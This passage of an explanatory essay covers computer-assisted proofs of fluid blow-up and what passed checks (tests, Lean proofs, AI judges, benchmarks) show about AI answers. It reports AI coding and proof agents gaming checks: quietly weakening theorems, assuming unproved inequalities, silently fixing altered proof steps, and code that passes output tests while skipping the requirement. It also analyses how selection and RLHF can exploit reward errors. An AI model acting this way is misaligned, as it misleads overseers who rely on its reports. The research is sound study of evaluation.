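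They first computed an approximate profile. Near the wall, the Euler equations resemble the simpler two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, whose unknowns are the fluid's vorticity (its local rate of spin) and its density. In the profile, vorticity grows like 1/(T − t) and lengths shrink roughly like (T − t)^2.92. Each time the remaining time, T − t, falls to a tenth of its value, the vorticity grows tenfold and the structure becomes about 830 times narrower.

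Next, they wrote the true flow as the profile plus a perturbation. The perturbation changes for three reasons: the linearised equations act on it, it acts on itself through the nonlinear terms, and the profile's residual keeps pushing it. If E measures its size, the aim is an inequality such as

dE/dt ≤ −λE + CE² + ε.

Here λ is the stability margin, the rate at which the linearised equations damp the perturbation. C bounds the nonlinear effects, and ε bounds the residual. The argument closes if

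4Cε < λ².

Under this condition, damping outweighs both other terms over a range of perturbation sizes, so a perturbation that starts below that range cannot grow past it. This is essentially the Newton–Kantorovich condition with β = 1/λ, L = 2C and ρ = ε. In both cases, a linear effect must outweigh a residual before the quadratic term becomes too large.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that λ = 0.1, C = 10 and ε = 0.0001. Then 4Cε = 0.004 and λ² = 0.01, so the condition 4Cε < λ² holds, and the perturbation stays below 0.0089 if it starts below 0.0089. If the stability margin λ were half as large, λ² would be only 0.0025, and the same profile with the same residual would fail the condition. The residual would have to be less than 0.0000625 to meet it.

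Chen and Hou's actual condition is more flexible because it limits the residual separately at each point and allows much larger values far from the centre of the blow-up. The completed proof shows that the magnified flow stays close to a nonzero profile for all rescaled time, so the real flow must blow up. The proof doesn't require an exact steady state to exist.

The stability margin depends on the norm. Chen and Hou explain this with a simplified model of the flow near the centre, in which a density perturbation grows at rate 0.5 while the flow carries it outward. Its distance from the centre grows at rate 0.5 in one direction and 5.5 in the other. In the L² norm, the perturbation grows at rate 3.5, because the flow also spreads it over an ever larger area. In a maximum norm weighted by the inverse cube of the distance from the centre, it shrinks at rate 1 or faster, because the outward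 motion reduces the weight at a rate of at least 1.5, which more than offsets the growth of 0.5.

The drawback of the weighted norm is that it greatly magnifies the residual near the centre. A constant residual of 10⁻¹⁰ has a weighted size of 0.1 at a distance of 0.001 and 100 at a distance of 0.0001, and it is infinite at the centre. The residual must therefore vanish there at least as fast as the cube of the distance, and a numerical profile's residual does not do this without correction. Chen and Hou remove its constant, linear and quadratic terms exactly, using formulas derived from the profile's Taylor expansion. The main alternative was a norm with many derivatives. In the model, damping would require more than 14 derivatives, and a profile with a small residual in such a norm would be extremely difficult to construct.

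The full equations are harder because the velocity at each point depends on the vorticity everywhere. Standard theory bounds this effect, but its constants are not explicit or sharp enough for the proof. Chen and Hou derive sharp bounds for the most singular part. They approximate the smoother part by an operator that depends on the perturbation through only finitely many numbers. For each number, they numerically compute how the flow responds over time and prove a bound on the residual of that computed response. The proof therefore needs small residuals both for the profile and for the computed responses used to establish its stability.

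Hou, Yixuan Wang and Changhe Yang later used the same technique on the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction. They proved that Leray–Hopf solutions, which need not be smooth, are not always unique, even without an outside force.

### Profiles from neural networks

A physics-informed neural network can also search for a profile, but the zero function satisfies many profile equations exactly. The lowest possible residual then belongs to a solution in which nothing happens. For the one-dimensional Burgers equation, a simple model of a steepening wave, there are infinitely many other solutions too. At one standard scaling, every value of c gives a profile satisfying

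y + U + cU³ = 0.

Wang, Liu and colleagues built the required behaviour at the centre into the network, which excludes the zero function and fixes c. For Burgers, they reached an accuracy they consider sufficient for a rigorous proof. For the Boussinesq equations, their loss was four orders of magnitude below that of an earlier network, though they describe ways to improve precision in higher dimensions.

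*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, September 2026) reported a profile for the harder case of Euler flow in unbounded space with no outside force. A neural network learned both the profile and the speed at which the singularity moves along its axis. With Adam, the standard training method, the mean squared residual typically stopped improving at around 10⁻⁴. More elaborate methods reduced it to 10⁻⁶ and then to 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a typical residual of 10⁻⁵.

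They then replaced the network by piecewise polynomials and used interval arithmetic to bound the residual everywhere, as others had done for the PINNs described earlier. They proved bounds of order 10⁻⁵ in the L² norm and 10⁻³ in the maximum norm. The profile is very accurate, but whether it is accurate enough depends on λ and C. If the simple condition 4Cε < λ² applied with C = 100, a residual of 10⁻⁵ would be small enough for λ = 0.1 but not for λ = 0.01.

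Ganeshram and colleagues numerically optimised the weights in their norm and found damping over most of the region they computed. The exceptions are around two points where the rescaled flow is stationary, so perturbations might build up there. Near the point off the axis, the flow pushes perturbations away, so a norm with enough derivatives can provide damping. Near the point on the axis, this outward push almost vanishes, and the argument relies on a singular weight and a separate local analysis.

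*Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3* (Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues, 2026) reduces a full proof of stability to a large but finite list of explicit inequalities. If interval arithmetic confirms all of them with enough margin, the blow-up follows. The researchers had not yet certified these inequalities, and they write that some of their estimates may need sharpening. The announcement in Tensorial Professor: Anima on AI (2026), *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing*, has "stable" in its title but claims only evidence. Tao (2026) called the profile a promising candidate that appears numerically stable, and warned that proving its stability might still take enormous effort. The researchers had also checked derivations and algebra in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the inequalities still have to be certified.

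Earlier simulations by Hou and others gave a specific reason to doubt the profiles' stability. They used a family of equations in which raising a parameter strengthens the flow's transport of vorticity, up to the full Euler equations at 1. The simulations produced a travelling singularity at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 but not at 0.4, and the computed state became less stable as the parameter rose. The neural network found accurate profiles all the way to 1. Ganeshram and colleagues reasonably conclude that the profiles may persist where the simulations no longer reach them. But unstable profiles would give the same results, because minimising a residual can find an unstable steady state, such as a pencil balanced on its tip, as easily as a stable one.

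An unstable profile could still be part of a blow-up proof. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem requires the linearised equation to be invertible, not damped, so it can prove that an unstable steady state exists. Getting from that steady state to a flow with finite energy would need a further argument. The framework of Duruisseaux and colleagues proves blow-up through stability, so it needs the damping.

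OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* settled the Euler question with a different method, which uses no numerical profile. It proves blow-up in unbounded space, without a wall or an outside force, by adding ever finer oscillations to a smooth flow, each amplified by the flow before it. Each stage of the proof still turns an approximate solution into an exact one. A series of corrections leaves a small residual in the Euler equations, and a final correction cancels it.

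The numerical approach succeeded for the Navier–Stokes equations. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the proof of blow-up without an outside force that Levent Alpöge and Buckmaster produced in November 2026 with heavy use of AI. They computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then used rigorous perturbation theory to prove that an exact solution exists. The proof also has a Lean version.

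## What a passed check shows about an AI system's answer

People who use AI systems, like engineers with a computed solution, usually don't know the right answer, so they rely on proxy checks such as software tests, proof checkers or another AI model's judgment. A check is sufficient if every answer that passes it is right, and necessary if every right answer passes it. Krawczyk's test is sufficient but not necessary, because it is inconclusive for some boxes that contain exactly one root. Casting out nines is necessary but not sufficient. Many checks are neither, but right answers pass them more often than wrong ones do.

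### A counterexample that anyone can check

Four months before the Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

The conjecture is about rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. If the determinant of a rule's matrix of partial derivatives is nonzero at a point, the rule gives different outputs for different inputs close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind reverses the first. No two inputs, however far apart, could then have the same output.

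Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives the example in full. With u = 1 + xy, the rule turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second, u is −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The other outputs take about as long to work out.

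The determinant must also be constant, and it is −2 everywhere. A computer algebra program can confirm this by expanding it. Evaluating the determinant at finitely many points would also be enough, though it would not be for a general function. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so if it equals −2 on a grid with 19 values for each variable, it equals −2 everywhere.

Finding the example was much harder than checking it. By Tao's formula, a determinant of this degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term (the post misstates the total as 1,299), and all of them must be zero. The check does not depend on how Claude Fable found the example or how often it is wrong about other things.

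Ramos and colleagues repeated the check in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They also proved that the formulas in their determinant are the derivatives of the rule, so the formal calculation is about the right object. The counterexample extends to every dimension above three by leaving the additional variables unchanged. The conjecture for two variables is still open.

### Tests that every right answer must pass

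Few answers can be checked so conclusively. Programmers usually test code by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, and the only test is that it returns 5 for the list 1, 5, 3. A program that always returns the second number would pass. Like a residual at collocation points, a set of tests gives no information about inputs it doesn't cover.

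As with casting out nines, a failure is much more informative than a pass, if the test itself is correct. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this asymmetry one-sided verifiability. The public tests that come with a programming problem are necessary conditions for correctness, so a program that fails one is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still contain errors they don't detect. Xu and colleagues therefore train models to avoid answers that fail, without rewarding those that pass.

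How often is a passed answer wrong? Suppose a check passes every right answer and 20 percent of wrong ones. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, all 600 pass, together with 80 of the 400 wrong ones. A passed answer is then wrong 80 times in 680, or about 12 percent of the time. If only 200 of the 1,000 are right, 160 wrong answers pass along with them, and a passed answer is wrong 160 times in 360, or about 44 percent of the time. In general, if a share p of the answers is right and the check passes a share f of the wrong ones, the share of wrong answers among those that pass is

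(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

A stability constant limits the error of each individual candidate, but the false-acceptance rate f does not. Even the average reliability of a pass depends on p, which is usually unknown. A program that passes a given test suite is therefore more likely to be correct if a good programmer wrote it than if a bad one did.

A second check helps only if it catches mistakes the first one misses. If it also passes 20 percent of wrong answers, independently of the first, only 4 percent of wrong answers pass both. With 200 right answers in 1,000, the share of wrong answers among those that pass falls from 44 to 14 percent. If the second check passes exactly the same wrong answers as the first, the share stays at 44 percent.

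Xu and colleagues measured how several checks performed on answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of right answers in the table is calculated from their published figures.

| Problems | Check | Answers that are right | Wrong answers that pass | Passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | public tests | 6% | 12% | 65% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | public tests | 25% | 11% | 24% |
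| CodeContests (programming) | public tests | 25% | 9% | 21% |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | format and allowed values | 19% | 65% | 73% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | the model looks for its own errors | 51% | 88% | 46% |

The tests for TACO and LiveCodeBench are about equally strict, but an answer that passes is wrong far more often on TACO because the model is much worse at those problems.

The OlympiadBench check only correlates with correctness, because the model can miss errors and can also report errors that don't exist. When it reported an error, the answer was wrong 96 percent of the time. But it missed seven out of eight wrong answers, so a pass was very weak evidence that an answer was correct. Of all answers, 49 percent were wrong, compared with 46 percent of those that passed.

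### What a Lean proof leaves open

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms by fixed rules, which makes it a sufficient check for the statement as written in Lean. It doesn't check whether that statement is faithful, the term mathematicians use when a formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. A proof of an unfaithful statement can pass, just as a solution to the wrong equation can have a small residual.

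Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. They give three formal versions, which say in words:

- A: If K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that, for every y in K, f(y) ≤ f(x).
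- B: The same, without the condition that K is not empty.
- C: If K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

All three compile, so they are well formed in Lean. Version A is faithful. Version B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. An attempt to prove it would probably expose the mistake.

Version C is true only because x may depend on y. Choosing x = y proves it for any function, continuous or not. For example, f(x) = x on the open interval (0, 1) satisfies the conclusion of C but has no maximum. Lean would accept this proof, but a reader who saw only that the "extreme value theorem" had passed would learn nothing about maxima.

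The English sentence also omits the condition that K is not empty, so B is the more literal translation. Mathematicians assume that condition without thinking about it, but Lean checks only the formal text, so a faithful translation has to state what they meant.

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19 percent of the formal statements that a leading translation system produced for graduate-level analysis were unfaithful to the English. They also deliberately altered correct formal statements, for example by dropping a condition, and measured how many of the alterations different checks caught. Compiling caught 11 percent. Trying to prove each statement within a short time limit caught 41 percent (the paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure for compiling). A language model that compared the formal statement with the English one caught 63 percent. Their own method, which tests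 whether the formal statement has the consequences the English one should have, caught 90 percent. Each check wrongly flagged 2 or 3 percent of the faithful statements.

If 19 percent of statements were unfaithful and the same detection rates applied, 17 percent of those that compiled would still be unfaithful, compared with 8 percent of those that passed the language model's check and 2 percent of those that passed the new method. Real mistakes may be harder or easier to catch than the artificial ones.

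Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, found a higher rate for an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could revise each statement after seeing Lean's error messages. Of 227 statements from university textbooks, 198 compiled (87.2 percent). Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged 131 of these faithful (57.7 percent of the total). Three human reviewers examined the other 67 statements that compiled, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed errors in 54. An expert checked 70 of the 131 accepted statements and found 67 faithful. These results suggest that about 30 percent of the statements that compiled were unfaithful.

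The second judge made little difference. Across all the systems tested, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 statements, and Gemini accepted all but 17 of them.

Some errors came from conventions in Lean's mathematical library. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent translated this almost word for word. But the library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the formal conditions but does not contain the identity. GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 out of 10, Gemini gave it 10, and the human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

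Newer models did much better on the same textbook statements. At the first attempt, 94.3 percent of GPT-6 Astra's translations and 96.0 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's compiled, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3 percent from each model. Zhang and colleagues had two other models review the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected, and they found only four translation errors. One reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5 itself, although Lean proofs independently showed that some translations with different grades were equivalent. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the overall error rates are unknown. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

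Zhang and colleagues explain the change by applying the false-acceptance arithmetic to rejections. As a system improves, an imperfect judge's rejections become less reliable, although its acceptances become more reliable. Suppose that a judge misjudges 10 percent of faithful statements and 10 percent of unfaithful ones. If 30 percent of the statements are unfaithful, 79 percent of the rejections are justified. If only 1 percent are unfaithful, 8 percent of the rejections are justified, while the share of accepted statements that are unfaithful falls from 4.5 to 0.1 percent.

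On longer projects, newer models have still changed the statement to be proved. Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, asked agents to formalize proofs about numerical methods. When not explicitly told otherwise, Claude Code assumed inequalities that it should have proved. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra at low effort, could not prove Taylor's theorem for several variables and proved the one-variable version instead. The instructions included the line "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem," where "sorry" is Lean's marker for a missing proof. When the researchers reminded Codex of this, it restored the full theorem and left it unproved. Aristotle, a specialized proof system, then proved it.

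Even when the formal statement is faithful, a Lean proof doesn't show that the informal proof it was translated from is correct. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed single steps in informal proofs and asked seven models to translate them. For example, they might change 2x = 14 to 2x = 16 in a proof that starts from 2x + 3 = 17. The models often restored the original step without flagging the change, so Lean can accept the translation even though the informal proof contains an error. The theorem is true, but a student checking their own argument would wrongly conclude that it worked.

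### Code that passes its tests but maintainers reject

Tests of AI-written code also leave requirements out. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, became one of the main benchmarks for coding models. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code. The change must pass two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything that worked before. In real projects, the maintainers, who are responsible for the code, review each change before merging it.

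In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which compares the two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.) Four maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 problems, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025).

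Maintainers can disagree about good code, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI-written changes by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34 percent counts as 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, and their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

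The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 changes. The true rate for human-written changes could be from about 55 to 81 percent based on sampling error alone, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the main result doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even at 55 percent the maintainers would be applying a much stricter standard than the tests.

Some of the rejected changes solved the problem but had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not solve the problem. Only the second group counts as false acceptances in the strict sense, so the false acceptance rate must be lower than half. Half is the relevant figure for somebody who wants to merge a change without further work, but it is too pessimistic for somebody who only wants to know whether the change works.

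METR lists other caveats. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The maintainers worked without the automated tools they normally use, and they may have recognized some of the old human-written changes. But METR also told the maintainers not to require new tests, which favoured the models.

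The study also suggested that acceptance rates were rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. This result is weak, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues from the same data that acceptance rates had not risen at all, but five models are too few to settle this.

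An earlier, smaller study by METR (2025) had similar results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38 percent of a set of much larger tasks, but when METR's staff manually reviewed 15 of the model's changes, they found none ready to merge as it stood.

Later measurements on newer models use different tasks and criteria, so they don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers wrote the tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and other changes receive a score for quality. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest.

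In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning through a new function. For warnings of several lines, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The program's output was the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer counted this as a reason not to merge, because if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

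In November 2026, a benchmark called SWE-CoWork gave 11 models assignments in a simulated software company, where colleagues held different and sometimes conflicting pieces of the requirements. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63 percent of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8 percent of the assignments. The first figure counts individual tests and the second counts whole assignments, so the gap does not mean that most of the passed work was wrong. If each assignment had six independent tests with a 63 percent chance of passing, a model would pass all six about 6 percent of the time.

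### Tests that reject correct work

Passing a test is necessary for a correct answer only if the test checks nothing beyond what the task requires. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark, but later found that many remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

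In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of these, the original fix solved three issues with a mathematical function, but the description covers only one of them and the tests cover all three.

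The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of all 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. METR's maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have merged a change for only one of those problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked for working code that the tests reject, while maintainers can turn down working code for its style. METR's sample was also not limited to problems that a strong model kept failing, and with only 27 problems, the true rate could be close to a fifth.

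A pass on a faulty problem can be a sign that the model has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the real project had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

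OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of human engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30 percent. Some tests again rejected correct work, while others covered too little of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. The human reviewers chose inadequate coverage as the most common fault for 9.4 percent of the tasks, and the agents for 4.1 percent. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for every leaderboard to publish the results of such audits.

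The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, only 70 percent are sound, so a model with a score of 80.3 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct work, but the score does not show how many.

A benchmark score can also be accurate even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the tests reject 20 percent of the right answers and pass 20 percent of the wrong ones. The model scores 50 percent, its true success rate, because the two kinds of error cancel. Yet one in five of the answers that passed is wrong, and one in five of those that failed is right.

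## What happens when models are trained or selected to pass the check

A check's error rate, measured on one set of answers, can change once developers use the check to choose answers. They either generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the model by rewarding answers that pass. Both methods favour whatever raises the score, whether that is quality or a mistake in the check. For a similar reason, networks trained to reduce a residual keep errors that the residual controls only weakly.

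### Keeping the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection means generating N answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Suppose that true quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A perfect check has ρ = 1 and a useless one has ρ = 0. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that the expected quality of the chosen answer is then exactly ρ times what a perfect check would achieve.

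The proof takes three steps. Quality can be written as

quality = ρ × score + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z has mean 0 and is independent of the scores. The choice depends only on the scores, so Z still averages zero for the chosen answer, and its expected quality is ρ times its expected score. The highest of N scores has the same expected value as the highest of N qualities, because both have the same distribution.

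A perfect check choosing among ten answers selects one that is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical answer. With 1,000 answers, the figure is 3.24. For a check with ρ = 0.5, the figures are 0.77 and 1.62. The same check's score overstates the chosen answer's quality by 0.77 with ten answers and by 1.62 with 1,000. A developer using this check would need about 570 answers to do as well as a perfect check does with ten.

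In this model, more selection always improves quality, but more slowly than it would with a perfect check. Outside the normal case, more selection can also lower quality. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, the task was to find a short program that reproduces eight given outputs, and the check was a simple formula based on how often each operation appears in the program. A single random program got 8 percent of the outputs right. Selecting the program with the best actual results from 2,048 raised this to 83 percent. When programs were selected by the formula instead, results peaked at about 512 programs and fell to 10 percent at 2,048, while the formula's score kept rising.

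In a larger version of the test, quality levelled off instead of falling. The correlation was about 0.50, but selecting among 4,096 programs with the check achieved only 32 percent of what a perfect check would have. When language models judged real code, the correlation was only about 0.12, yet selecting among 32 candidates achieved 74 percent of the best possible result. Correlation can mislead in either direction because it measures the fit over all answers, while selection depends on how well the check ranks the few at the top.

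A check can mislead even when nobody is trying to fool it. Reddy and Karmakar found that selecting among ordinary, honest answers was enough to produce gaps of 0.53 between a judge's score and the true one. When they prompted a model to mislead the judge, the judge's scores did not rise.

### One bad answer in ten thousand

A check can be extremely accurate on average and still fail completely under selection, if its errors fall on rare answers. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer:

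| Kind of answer | Frequency | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9.99% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The average error is 0.0001. A test on 1,000 random answers would find no error at all nine times out of ten. Best-of-N selection finds the flawed answers anyway:

| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true value |
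|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Up to 100 answers, the check works almost perfectly. Training that maximises the score without restraint would end in the last row, with a model that gives only flawed answers and loses 0.9 compared with the best choice.

Coverage determines how large this loss can be. Suppose that every kind of answer makes up at least a share ψ of the data, and that the average error is ε. The errors on any two kinds then add up to at most ε/ψ. The highest-scoring kind can be worse than the best kind only by as much as the errors on the two can hide, so

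loss ≤ ε/ψ.

In the example, ε and ψ are both 0.0001, which gives a limit of 1, close to the actual loss of 0.9. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.01, the average error would have to be one millionth or less. For any given ψ, a low enough average error is sufficient, but no single threshold works for every dataset because the flawed answers could always be rarer. The bound on value errors in reinforcement learning had the same weakness.

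### When extreme scores are mostly errors

The size of the errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as quality plus an independent error and analyzes what happens when only answers above some score are accepted. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted answers eventually falls back to the average for all answers as the threshold rises. If extreme errors become rare faster than exponentially and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted answers grows without limit.

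In an example of the first case, quality has a standard normal distribution. The score is exact for 999 answers in 1,000 and too high for the remaining one. When there is an error, it is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds y is 1/y³.

| Lowest accepted score | Accepted answers with an error | Average quality | Average quality if scores were exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
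| 3 | 7% | 3.15 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 47% | 2.77 | 4.23 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.88 | 5.19 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 0.31 | 10.10 |

The correlation between score and quality is above 0.998, so in the normal case this check would lose less than 0.2 percent of the possible gain. But an answer of quality 5 appears only about three times in ten million, and large errors are much more common. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the result, because the accepted answers are no worse than they would be without selection.

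The independence assumption matters, and Kwa and colleagues write that it seems to be violated in practice. Suppose every score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 2. The average quality of accepted answers then grows without limit as the threshold rises. Now remove the error from every answer whose quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. The check has become more accurate, but the average quality of accepted answers can no longer grow past about 1. An excellent answer now passes a high threshold only if its quality alone exceeds it, and such answers are much rarer than mediocre ones with large positive errors.

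Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it. They also penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's output. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

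With the errors in the table, suppose a model gives answers with an error above 1,000 one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original model. If the errors are above a million, one such answer in 100,000 is enough for the same rise, and the divergence is 0.0004. Average quality doesn't change in either case. The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them.

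Kwa and colleagues examined two small open reward models from 2024 to see whether their rewards had heavy tails. The rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked approximately normal, and a search for unusually high rewards found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. This is reassuring about those two models, but it doesn't rule out heavy-tailed errors in others. Light-tailed errors can still do harm if they depend on quality.

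### When the score leaves something out

Besides the accidental measurement errors discussed so far, a score can be wrong because it omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with attributes that all contribute to true utility and compete for limited resources. An AI system maximises a proxy that includes only some of them.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 2, and that the other two start at 6, so utility starts at 16. The system maximises only revenue plus engagement. It raises both equally and, once the sum of squares reaches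 100, lowers diversity and well-being equally so that it can keep raising them. Utility first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, but then falls to 14.1 because the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens in general. If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

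Their main theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. It concerns the set of all states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given utility, ignoring any minimum values for the attributes. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every level of utility, then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some level, the system can maximise some proxy while utility keeps returning to at least that level.

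Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition because it is both too weak and too strong. Suppose we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, so utility is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so the compactness condition holds. A system that maximises only x ends at about (4.25, 0), where utility is 4.25. That is worse than where we began if we started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but slightly better if we started at (2, 2), with utility 4. Compactness alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because the theorem describes only what would happen if beauty could fall much further.

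Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though maximising x still ruins y under such functions. Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that its fall to the minimum would leave us worse off than we are now, whatever else improved. The condition correctly holds for (3, 3) and fails for (2, 2).

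I find this objection convincing as a point about the theorem, though it leaves the basic worry intact.

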